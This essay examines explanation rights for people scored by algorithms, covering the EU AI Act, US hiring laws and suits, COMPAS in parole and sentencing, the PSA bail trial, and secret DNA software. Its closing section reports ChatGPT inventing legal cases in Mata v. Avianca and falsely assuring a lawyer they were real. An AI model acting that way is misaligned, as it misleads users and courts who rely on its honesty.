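Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an employer makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if a person is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant can then ask the employer to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but has no right to question the model.

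Tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates are on the high-risk list, according to the National Law Review's *EU Nears Approval of Agreement to Delay Rules for AI Use*. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) adds that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, such a tool may still count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, did not explicitly postpone it, but it did postpone the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, until December 2, 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies because the list of high-risk uses hasn't changed. An employer could reply that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

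The act also favours employers by exempting high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. Under a literal reading, applicants cannot invoke Article 86 against any hiring tool now in use, perhaps for years if vendors do not significantly change the designs. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

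#### US state and city rules

California's privacy regulator finalised rules in September 2025 for automated tools that make significant decisions, including in hiring. Businesses that already use such tools have until January 1, 2027, to comply. Employers must notify applicants before using the tool and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output in the applicant's case. Applicants can opt out in some situations, but an employer doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer. California's wider privacy law also lets people see and correct their data.

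The rules apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer is exempt if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This exemption could encourage real review, but someone would have to check that recruiters do more than click "approve". Separate state civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated tools for four years. These rules don't entitle applicants to an explanation, but the retained data can serve as evidence in a later discrimination claim.

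Colorado's 2024 AI act came closest to what applicants need. As passed, it required employers to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, including how much the AI contributed, and a chance to correct wrong data. Applicants could also appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the start to June 30, 2026, to allow time for further changes, so the law now in force may differ from these terms.

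New York City has enforced its audit law since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The audit compares selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 12% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. An audit that compares these rates can find the kind of pattern that participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had little chance of seeing. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio. A rejected applicant cannot learn from the audit why the tool ranked him where it did.

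#### The suits against Workday and Eightfold

Applicants who have no right to an explanation can still sue over the pattern of results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and got none of them. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

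Mobley could sue without knowing why any particular employer rejected him. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents about how its tool works, but it takes years and requires a lawyer.

Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are seeking something closer to an explanation in their case against Eightfold, another vendor. In January 2026 they argued that its reports on candidates count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law. The act requires an employer who plans to reject someone because of such a report to give that person a copy first, and it requires the company that produced the report to investigate alleged errors. Eightfold disputes the claims.

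If that argument succeeded, the applicant with ten years' experience could see that the software had recorded only one year and have the error corrected, perhaps before losing the job. It would help a 55-year-old much less if his record was accurate and his score fell because the tool favoured recent graduates. He would have a better chance with a claim like Mobley's.

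## Courts

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee was killed. In July 2016, about 26 years later, New York's parole board refused to release him. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a place to stay waiting for him. But the board was concerned that he had scored high for prison misconduct on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates risk from official records and a questionnaire. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), written by a lawyer he had contacted from prison, describes how he tried to find out what had gone wrong.

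### The effect of one answer

Question 19 on the form asked whether Rodríguez appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked "yes", which Rodríguez thought was plainly wrong. He couldn't tell whether that answer had affected his risk score, because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret. A list of the questions wouldn't have told him either, since most of the 137 items on the questionnaire concern a person's needs and don't count towards the risk score, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* that the company issued under its new name, equivant.

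Rodríguez needed to know what his misconduct score would have been if the evaluator had ticked "no". Anyone with access to the software could have found out by changing that answer and running the program again, without revealing any weights. If the formula had been published, he could have worked out the score himself.

Rodríguez instead read other prisoners' results, with their permission, and found one man whose answers matched his own except on question 19. An evaluator then reassessed another prisoner, changing only that answer from "yes" to "no", and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was good evidence that the question mattered, although Rodríguez's own score might not have fallen as far, because the effect of one answer can depend on the others.

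In September 2016 a prison official agreed that the answer should change, but nobody ran a new assessment. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, argued that it didn't represent him, and won parole. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion article by the same lawyer, blames the secret weights for his failure to get the error corrected. The secrecy did make his task harder, but even after he persuaded the official, he had no right to have the software run again.

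A corrected score might not have freed Rodríguez sooner. In a sample of New York parole refusals, the Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that commissioners justified 60% by the original crime alone and another 30% by the crime together with current safety concerns. Their views of the risk often contradicted the COMPAS scores. Rodríguez therefore had reason to ask both how the software had calculated his score and how much the score had influenced the board's decision.

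### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known US ruling on secret risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors charged Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report to the sentencing judge included COMPAS bar charts rating him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

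Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the score without knowing how the software weighed its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Loomis could check the recorded answers to the 21 questions listed in the report, such as 12 for the number of previous arrests. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

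Checking the answers would have exposed Rodríguez's problem but not its effect. It would have helped Loomis even less, because he wanted to know what the software did with correct facts, including his sex. He believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court didn't settle who was right, but it upheld the use of sex on the ground that it made the scores more accurate. In a concurring opinion quoted in *Injustice Ex Machina*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

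The ruling allows judges to consider a COMPAS score, within limits.

| A judge may consider the score when | A judge may not use the score |
|---|---|
| Diverting a low-risk offender from prison | To decide whether to imprison someone |
| Assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community | As the deciding factor in that assessment |
| Setting the terms of probation or supervision | To decide how severe a sentence should be |

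The first row is hard to apply because a judge who may use a low score to keep someone out of prison will find it difficult to ignore a high one.

Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any report containing a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings:

1. The company has refused to disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
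2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
5. Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

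A Harvard Law Review comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that these warnings would change little. They don't indicate how serious the criticisms are, so a judge who takes the warnings seriously still doesn't know whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. The comment also raised the problem of anchoring, in which a number influences a person's judgment even when they have reason to distrust it.

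The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. That made the case a poor test of how secrecy harms a defendant. But if the score did anchor the judge's decision, he may not have known. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

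Keeping a risk score's calculation secret also limits the judge. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that a judge who doesn't know how much age or criminal history contributed to the score can't weigh other facts against it, such as a place on a drug treatment programme.

### A score that anyone can recompute

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a published point score for decisions about release before trial. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The scores come from nine factors, mainly previous convictions and missed court dates. Age is the only demographic factor, and race and gender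 play no part. Unlike Rodríguez, a defendant who finds someone else's conviction on his record can cross it out and add up the points again.

A second formula combines the scores with other factors, such as a county's resources and tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. A defendant who thinks this formula is too cautious is disagreeing with a policy, so recalculating the result won't resolve the dispute.

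Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw the assessment in some first hearings and not in others. In a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

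| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decision was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Decision was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation brought decisions closer to it by about 5.6 percentage points, but judges imposed cash bail almost exactly as often.

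It is difficult to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a defendant on cash bail would have done if the judge had released him on a signature. Randomisation gets round this. Call a decision wrong if the judge released someone who then offended, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have offended. The error rate is then:

r₁ + (b − r₀)

Of all defendants, r₁ is the share who were released on a signature and then offended, r₀ is the share who were released on a signature and did not offend, and b is the share who would not offend if released. Nobody knows b, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

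Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' error rates with and without the PSA. For missed court dates and violent crime, always following the PSA's recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on many people who didn't need it.

The trial shows that a readable score doesn't necessarily improve a judge's predictions. It compared the PSA with no score, not with a secret one, so it doesn't show that readability is useless. The results also come from interim data in one county, and judges who see the score in some cases may think differently about the cases without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the trial's data to simulate how the measured effect could depend on how courts divide cases among judges.

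A risk score can be just as accurate when its formula is public. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which very simple rules predicted reoffending about as well as complex models did. One such rule predicts an arrest if the person has more than three previous offences, is 21 or 22 and has two or three previous offences, or is a man aged 19 or 20. They don't recommend using this rule, but anyone who reads it can see what to object to.

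A readable score is little help when nobody may override it. ProPublica reports that a Louisiana law now gives much of the parole board's power to an algorithm called TIGER, which relies on factors prisoners can't change and doesn't count their efforts at rehabilitation. An explanation would help a prisoner whose record contained an error, but not someone like Rodríguez if his record was accurate and his achievements didn't count.

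### The code behind a DNA match

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software when a sample contains very little DNA or a mixture from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(DNA data if he did not)

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 multiplies the odds that the suspect contributed DNA by 1,000. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA raises them to 1 to 10, which makes the suspect about 9% likely to have contributed, not 99.9%. The ratio depends on assumptions, such as how many people's DNA is in the mixture.

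A defence expert who suspects that four people contributed to a DNA sample, rather than three, needs to rerun the program with that setting changed. An expert who doubts that the program performs the calculation its developer describes may need to read the source code. Disputes in US courts have mostly been about the code.

Billy Ray Johnson received a life sentence in California for burglaries and sexual assaults that he says he did not commit. The evidence included results from a program called TrueAllele. According to a New York Times article, the court refused his expert access to the code, although his lawyer had offered to accept a protective order barring its misuse or disclosure. In 2015 a California appeals court upheld a trade secret privilege for the same program in *People v. Chubbs*, and other courts have cited that ruling. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court took the opposite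 view in *State v. Pickett* and ordered access under a protective order.

Washington Monthly describes another TrueAllele case, in which a Pennsylvania judge denied Michael Robinson, a murder defendant, access to the code. The judge did so partly because the developer, Mark Perlin, might decline to testify if the court granted access, which would weaken the prosecution's case. The jury acquitted Robinson anyway. His acquittal shows that jurors can doubt a match without seeing the code, but not that access was unnecessary.

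The New York City medical examiner's office fought for years to keep the code of its own DNA program secret, although it had written the program with public money. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to give the code to one defendant. His experts soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to favour the prosecution.

### Trade secrecy and the right to test evidence

Developers argue that they would invest less in forensic software if rivals could copy it. Perlin has told courts that disclosure would let others reverse-engineer the technology that keeps his company solvent. Protective orders can fail, particularly in a small industry where the defendant's expert may work for a competitor. Coca-Cola once conceded disputed facts in a lawsuit instead of obeying an order to reveal its formula. Developers can also argue that testing the software on samples of known composition is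 better evidence of accuracy than reading the code.

Northpointe made a different argument for COMPAS, saying that every agency using its tools already had full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored does not have this access. The agency also has less reason than that person to look for mistakes.

Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all. The law protects trade secrets against competitors, and a defendant is not a competitor. Under a privilege, he also often has to show that the code is necessary to his case before he has seen it. *Innovating Criminal Justice* adds that developers don't need this secrecy to produce well-designed tools.

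STRmix's success gives some support to that view. STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order and still claimed 54% of the US market in 2017. Its developer told Washington Monthly that the business depended on training and support, not the code. One company's success doesn't prove that every company could do the same, but it makes predictions that disclosure would ruin a company less convincing.

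Testing on known samples is valuable, but it doesn't replace access. A program may do well on the mixtures its developer chose and badly on the one in this case. Years of use in New York had not revealed the hidden function. On balance, the case for disclosure under a protective order is stronger, because a wrongly convicted defendant can't get back years spent in prison, whereas a company can try to recover its losses from a leak in court.

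Many disputes can be resolved without seeing the code. Northpointe could have answered Rodríguez's question by showing him only a second score. A court could also let a defence expert run a DNA program on the case file with different settings. The developer would risk much less than by disclosing its code, and refusing would be much harder to justify.

### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would make courts test some machine output before admitting it. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that the rule was first proposed in November 2024 and that the relevant committee approved it on June 10, 2025. The Supreme Court must also adopt the rule before it can take effect, and Congress can reject it.

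The rule would apply when a party offers AI-generated evidence without a human expert. The evidence would have to meet a standard equivalent to *Daubert*, the test federal judges use to assess expert testimony by factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Courts could not presume that output is reliable just because it comes from a computer.

This would prevent a party from avoiding questions about an expert's methods by presenting the software's output alone. But it would do little for the people in these cases. An expert normally presents DNA results, so the existing rules on expert testimony already cover them. Most criminal trials take place in state courts, which have their own rules. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail *Daubert*, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. Software can also pass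 a reliability test based on its overall error rate even if the defendant can't question its result in his case.

### How a court differs from a clinic

A triage nurse has minutes to question a rating, and the patient may not know there is one. A criminal case can last months or years, and the defendant usually has a lawyer whose job is to find weaknesses in the other side's evidence. Loomis obtained a hearing, where an expert testified that the sentencing judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

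A motivated opponent can find things that nobody else would look for. Daniel Rigmaiden, charged with fraud in 2008, represented himself for years and insisted that police had located him with a secret device. He eventually proved it, starting from the word "Stingray", handwritten in a 14,000-page file. A Stingray is a machine that imitates a mobile phone mast. Some courts later ruled that police had to get a warrant to use one.

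Judges also have to give reasons, whereas a nurse seldom has to write a justification for accepting a green tile. In Wisconsin, failing to explain the reasoning behind a sentence is an error that a higher court can correct. But a judge can meet this duty with reasons that played little part in the decision, so Babic and Cohen's objection to after-the-fact explanations of software applies to judges too.

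These advantages are often unavailable in practice. Most US defendants plead guilty, so no one questions the prosecution's evidence at a trial. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision about release from paper files, without a live hearing at which the defendant could point out an error in the score.

Cost is the other obstacle. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an expert needs 200 hours at $300 an hour to review a DNA program thoroughly. Few defendants could afford the $60,000. If prosecutors used the program against 500 people, they could split the bill and pay $120 each, but no single defendant could organise the others. A court or a public defenders' office could commission one review and share the results. Rerunning a questionnaire with one answer changed would take minutes, so cost wouldn't justify refusing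 to do it.

### Citations that nobody looked up

When lawyers use language models for legal research, the citations are the part most likely to be false. A citation names a court, a date and a volume, so anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether the case exists, but invented cases have still reached courts.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, a lawyer filed a brief in 2023 citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. He had questioned the output, but only by asking ChatGPT itself whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

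Checking a model's citations is usually worth the time. Suppose 1% of them are invented and a brief contains 20. The chance of at least one invented case is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Looking up all 20 at two minutes each takes 40 minutes. If an invented case takes up 20 hours of the lawyer's time in explanations, corrections and penalties, a lawyer who doesn't check loses 3.6 hours on average. But invented citations look like real ones, and a lawyer who has seen many genuine ones may stop expecting errors.

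Each filing found to cite an invented case shows that someone failed to make an available check. Even a complete count of these filings would not show how often lawyers fail to check. It would leave out lawyers who looked up an invented citation and deleted it, as well as invented cases that nobody noticed, which are more likely when the other side has no lawyer.

Courts could catch citations to nonexistent cases without waiting for a reader to become suspicious. They could require a link to every cited case, or run each filing through software that compares its citations with a database of real decisions. Somebody would still have to read each decision to find out whether it supports the lawyer's argument.
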